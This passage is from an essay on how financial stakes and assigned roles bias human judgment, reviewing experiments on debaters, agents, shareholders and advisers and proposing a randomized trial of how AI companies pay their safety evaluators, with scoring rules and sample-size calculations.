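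The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a later version of the experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right. An evaluator who says she has allowed for the effect of her shares may therefore have corrected only a small part of the bias.

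Schwardmann and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, at four international debating tournaments with 473 debaters from 58 countries. The organisers randomly assigned each team to a side 15 minutes before the debate began. Just before speaking, the debaters estimated the probability that factual statements were true and that their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. They could win prizes for accuracy. Debaters arguing for a motion gave statements that favoured it a probability 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did, and rated their side's chances 6 points higher. Adjudicators at two of the tournaments, who had no side, gave estimates in between, so both teams' beliefs had shifted toward their assigned side.

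After debaters had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, the gap on facts was still about 5 points, and the gap in confidence had grown to about 8. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no detectable effect on factual beliefs. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts, but no less confident in their side. The bias came partly from preparation, because debaters collected more arguments for the side they had to defend. A safety evaluator who has to present the case for a release to customers or regulators could persuade herself in the same way, even on a cash salary.

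Owning shares gives people a financial interest without assigning them a position to argue. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018) tested the effect of ownership in an experiment with 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the 2015 election. The researchers randomly chose 1,036 of them to receive Israeli or Palestinian shares, or vouchers to buy shares, worth about $50 or $100. The new owners could trade for up to seven weeks. Moves towards peace tend to raise share prices in both economies, so the shares gave their owners a small financial interest in peace. The researchers asked about politics in separate anonymous surveys. Of the 840 people who accepted the offer, only one mentioned the election when asked what the study might teach researchers.

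People offered shares were about 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to vote for parties that wanted to restart peace talks, and 4 points less likely to vote for parties sceptical of them. In the control group, 25% voted for the first kind of party and 36% for the second, so these are large effects for such small sums.

Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the changes in voting. Some participants had to sell their shares before election day and so had nothing to gain from the result, but the effect on their votes was at least as strong. A $50 stake had almost as much effect as a $100 stake. The new owners read more financial news, and those without trading experience became more optimistic about what a peace agreement would do for Israel's economy, though not for their own finances. Jha and Shayo conclude that owning shares led people to reassess the economic risks of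 continued conflict.

Owning shares can change an evaluator's sincere beliefs through learning as well as motivated reasoning. She may start to follow her company's sales and its competitors' launches, and so learn more about what a delay would cost. Every detail of her new view may be accurate, but she may still give too little weight to the danger because she has spent less time studying it.

Bankers in the American housing boom had much more at stake. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, examined the personal home purchases of mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities between 2004 and 2006. If these managers had secretly expected a crash, they should have sold their homes or at least bought cautiously. On average, they instead increased their exposure by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones, and their housing investments performed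 significantly worse, according to a passage quoted in Kling's *Knowledge vs. Incentives*.

This is good evidence that the managers believed what their industry told its customers. It is weaker evidence that their pay caused the belief, because people who trusted the housing market may have been more likely to take such jobs. In another account of their study, Cheng and colleagues mention wishful thinking and groupthink as possible causes. Higher penalties for lying would have done little to stop managers who were risking their own savings on the same mistaken belief.

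### What happens after the money goes

Selling a financial stake may not remove a person's bias if the stake has already changed what they believe. In a 2017 experiment on financial advice, Chen and Gesche offered some advisers a commission for recommending one particular asset, and those advisers kept giving biased advice after the commission ended. They were also 17 percentage points more likely than advisers without a commission to choose the asset for themselves, according to Schwardmann and colleagues' review. Keeping the same recommendation may have felt more honest to them, because reversing it as soon as the commission ended would have meant admitting that the money had influenced them.

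In *Bribing the Self*, published by Uri Gneezy and colleagues in 2020, some advisers learned which of two investments would earn them a commission before they assessed either one, while others assessed both first. Advisers who learned of the commission first were more biased. Among 900 online participants, the share who believed that their client would prefer the investment that paid the commission differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups. That figure comes from Schwardmann and colleagues' table, which appears to have swapped the groups' labels. Participants earned nothing for stating that belief accurately, so some may have been defending their advice.

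Both results, like the lawsuit experiment, suggest that a remedy works better before a person forms a view. An AI company should therefore replace an evaluator's shares with cash before she sees any evidence about a model. If she sells halfway through an assessment, someone else should make the judgment, because she will probably give much the same answer if asked again. The rule that lets an American judge sell shares in the middle of a case has the same weakness.

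Late divestment could still help with later judgments. Chen and Gesche's advisers were reconsidering the same assets, but an evaluator who sells her shares in January may be assessing a new model in June. She will have no stake in the company when she reads the new test results, though years of owning shares may have left her generally optimistic about it. Jha and Shayo still found an effect on voting intentions a year after their study, so a general outlook can persist after the shares that produced it are gone.

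A founder or long-serving manager can't go back and form their views without a stake, but a simple exercise may help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997, *Creating Convergence*) repeated the motorcycle case with 49 pairs of business students who knew their sides from the start. In 23 of the pairs, the students also had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the judge's award.

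| | No list | List of own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. In earlier work by the same researchers, telling people about the bias made no difference, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Training AI staff to recognise conflicts of interest may therefore achieve little unless they also have to write down the best reasons for thinking their own model is unsafe. Some of the improvement may have come from students guessing what the experimenters wanted, since the instructions warned them that people are often too optimistic about their own case.

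### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the original lawsuit experiment under tighter laboratory control. Participants who learned their side early were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis of the old and new data together, which compared how well rival explanations fit, put most of the weight on there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success, because the effect was in the same direction and biased weighing of the legal arguments explained the fall in settlements. It would be fairer to call it a partial success and to treat the size of the original effect as unreliable.

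The debating effects were also modest, averaging about a fifth of the size of comparable laboratory effects. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured striking laboratory results. The debaters also divided money between charities, some of which supported one side's cause. Before the debate, their assigned side had no clear effect on how they divided it, although it had changed their factual beliefs.

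In the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents, the way agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Moore and colleagues paid some agents a fixed $9, some according to the price their client achieved, and some through future business that the client could award. Agents on the fixed fee gained nothing by helping their client and could earn a small reward for accuracy, but they still leaned towards the client's side.

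If that result holds more widely, paying evaluators in cash would leave most of the bias in place, because the bias would come from working for the company. But the experiment had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, or about nine in each, so it could have missed a sizeable effect of money. The sums were also tiny compared with $4 million in shares. In the later version, every agent received a fixed fee and the bias appeared again. The estimates of agents who never met their client differed from the experts' figure by $1.4 million in the client's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but that difference could be due to chance.

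More money may even produce less self-deception. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell someone else that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than people paid nothing, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so people paid $1 preferred to think they had meant what they said.

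That experiment was small, and its participants had first said something they knew to be false. But it is still a reason not to use the earlier exposure formula to measure how distorted a belief is. A founder with $20 billion at stake may know that he wants a release to go ahead because of the money, while an evaluator with a modest grant may never suspect that it has influenced her judgment. The formula is more useful for estimating how tempting it would be to misreport.

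Bias can also fade when people have to deal with someone who disagrees. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that the two sides in simulated wage negotiations had closer ideas of a fair wage after bargaining than before. The debaters' disagreement hardly shrank, perhaps because they were trying to win and didn't need to reach an agreement. Thompson and Loewenstein also found that more background information made the bias worse. A long file of evidence on an AI model likewise gives an evaluator more material to support whichever conclusion she prefers.

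### Comparing AI researchers by employer

None of these experiments involved AI risk. Comparing the average estimates of disaster risk from researchers at AI companies and at universities would be a poor test of whether equity affects beliefs, because the two groups differ in much more than what they own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company mostly hires people who are worried about AI.

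| | Estimate when hired | Estimate two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | 30% | 20% |
| University researchers | 20% | 20% |

A survey in the second year would show no difference between the groups, even though the company researchers' estimates had fallen by a third. This could easily happen at Anthropic, which drew most of its early staff from people worried about AI safety. At a company that attracted optimists, a survey would show a large gap even if equity had no effect.

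Even the fall from 30% to 20% would not prove that equity caused it. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal safety work, which may reassure them. They spend their days with colleagues who have chosen to build the technology. The company may also promote people who sincerely believe in its plans, because they argue for those plans better. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters received higher scores when their beliefs happened to match their assigned side.

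It is just as hard to tell whether losing equity changes the beliefs of people who leave AI companies. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic equity when he resigned over safety, so his concern came before the loss and is not evidence that losing equity makes people worry. A former employee may also sound more alarmed only because they can now speak freely. OpenAI's old exit agreements threatened the equity of former employees who criticised it, so someone who spoke out only after that threat ended may have held the same opinion for years.

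Joe Carlsmith published his estimate of AI risk when he announced his move to Anthropic. If he publishes another after holding equity for some years, readers will have a rare before-and-after comparison. But it will cover only one person, whose job, colleagues and information all changed at the same time as his finances.

Anthropic's share sale offers a larger natural experiment. Its employees can sell more of their stock after the company reports its 2026 results, so researchers could ask for their risk estimates shortly before and after that date. It would be better to study everyone who becomes able to sell than to compare sellers with non-sellers, which would be misleading because the most worried employees may be the keenest to sell. But they all become able to sell at about the same time, so a new model or a security incident that month could change their views as much as the money.

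### A trial of evaluators' pay

Random assignment would solve most of these problems. Several AI companies could run a joint trial with newly hired evaluators and leave its management to an outside research group:

1. Before the companies grant any equity, each evaluator privately estimates a set of risks.
2. The research group randomly assigns evaluators to receive cash, equity of the same value, or equity that the company exchanges for cash after a year.
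3. Every six months, all the evaluators study the same files of test results. They send private estimates to the research group and signed reports to their employers.
4. Outside experts with no AI investments judge the same files without seeing which company built the model or what its staff concluded.
5. The research group scores every forecast once the outcome is known.

The group that switches from equity to cash shows whether the timing of divestment matters. If its members' estimates stay close to the shareholders' after the switch, while people paid in cash from the start give different estimates, late divestment has failed to change beliefs. The evaluators should see some new files after the switch, so that the researchers can distinguish a general outlook from a reluctance to change an earlier answer.

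The companies couldn't fairly force anyone to give up a possible fortune, so they would have to recruit people willing to accept any of the three forms of pay. These volunteers may care less about money than most employees do, so the trial might underestimate the bias. Evaluators paid in cash would still work among shareholders and might absorb their optimism, so the trial can measure the effect of one person giving up equity but not of a whole company doing so.

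The questions need clear answers within a reasonable time. "Will a second team get this model to complete the hacking test within 30 days?" is much better than "Is this model dangerous?", and it has an answer whether or not the company releases the model. Questions about real accidents are harder to score, because a company that takes a warning seriously may prevent the accident. Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored in time to be useful, so for the largest risks the trial would have to rely on comparisons with the outside experts.

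Schwardmann and colleagues used a scoring rule that would also work here. Each forecaster receives a chance of winning a prize:

**chance of winning = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator who believes that an event has a 30% chance expects to win 79% of the time if she reports 30%, and 75% of the time if she reports 10%. Honesty gives her the best odds, but with a $1,000 prize, the lie costs her only $40 on average. Someone with $400,000 at risk will hardly notice that, so secrecy matters more than the prize. The research group should hold the answers outside the company and never release anyone's individual estimates.

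The outside experts' estimates are a useful comparison, but they aren't necessarily correct, because evaluators inside the company may know things about the model that no file contains. When shareholders give lower estimates than colleagues paid in cash, scoring the forecasts can help explain the difference. The shareholders have probably learned something if their forecasts turn out to be more accurate, but bias is the more likely explanation if they turn out to be less accurate.

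### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that evaluators' estimates of a risk typically vary by 25 percentage points (the standard deviation), and the researchers want to detect a 10-point difference between those paid in equity and those paid in cash. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, which corresponds to 1.96 in the formula below. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which corresponds to 0.84. The number of people needed in each group is then:

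**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 10² = 98**

That makes 196 people for two groups, almost four times the team of 50 evaluators considered earlier. Detecting a smaller difference of 7 points, like the one between the debaters' factual beliefs, would take 200 people per group, and detecting a 5-point difference would take 392 per group.

Measuring the same people twice can greatly reduce these numbers. Much of the variation comes from lasting differences between people, such as some evaluators being more pessimistic than others. Researchers remove this variation by looking only at how much each person's estimate changes. The reduction depends on the correlation between people's first and second estimates, where 1 means the second is perfectly predictable from the first. The table shows how many people are needed to detect a 10-point difference.

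| Correlation between first and second estimates | One group, before and after | Two groups, comparing their changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 98 per group |
| 0.8 | 20 | 40 per group |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 per group |

The single group needs only 20 people, but if they became less worried during the year, nobody could tell whether their equity or a reassuring new safety method was the cause. Comparing them with the second group, which sees the same news, solves this problem. With a correlation of 0.8, the full trial with three groups would need about 120 people. The six companies that signed the White House accord could contribute 20 each.

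A correlation of 0.5 gives no saving over measuring two groups once, so the questions need careful wording. If the evaluators misunderstand them or answer in a hurry, their estimates will vary for reasons unrelated to pay. Asking about several similar risks and averaging the answers would make each person's score steadier.

For very unlikely disasters, the researchers should compare the ratios between estimates instead of looking for a 10-point difference. If one evaluator puts a risk at 1% and another at 0.1%, they differ by less than one point, but the first thinks the disaster is ten times as likely. The researchers should also recalculate the sample size for this comparison from a pilot study.

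### Telling belief, reporting and appearance apart

The trial should also measure public trust by showing people an evaluator's report with a line stating how the company pays her. The next table shows invented results for evaluators paid in equity and evaluators paid in cash. In each case, the outside experts put the risk at 30%.

| What cash pay changed | Private estimate, equity / cash | Signed estimate, equity / cash | Readers who trust the report, equity / cash |
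|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 20% / 30% | 20% / 30% | 40% / 60% |
| Reporting only | 30% / 30% | 20% / 30% | 40% / 60% |
| Appearance only | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 40% / 60% |

If cash pay changes beliefs, the two groups' private estimates differ. If it changes only what people are willing to report, the private estimates match, but people with equity sign lower ones. If it changes only appearances, neither the private nor the signed estimates change, but readers trust the report more. That last result would be worse than no effect, because the public would have more confidence in a report that still understated the risk. Trust rises by the same amount in all three cases, so a company can't use a survey of public trust to show that its evaluators have become less biased.

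Evaluators who doubt the promise of secrecy might give the same guarded answer in private as in public, and a change in what they report could then be mistaken for a change in what they believe. The researchers could test for this by telling a random half of the evaluators exactly who will hold their answers and how. If that half gives noticeably higher estimates of risk, the others were probably understating theirs.

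A trial with 40 people per group and a correlation of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Finding no difference would be good evidence against a 10-point effect, but the trial could easily miss a 5-point effect, which might decide a close vote on a release.

An AI company could begin collecting evidence without waiting for a full trial by asking every new evaluator to leave dated estimates with an outside trustee before receiving any shares. This would take each person about an hour, and nobody can reconstruct those estimates once the shares have started to vest.
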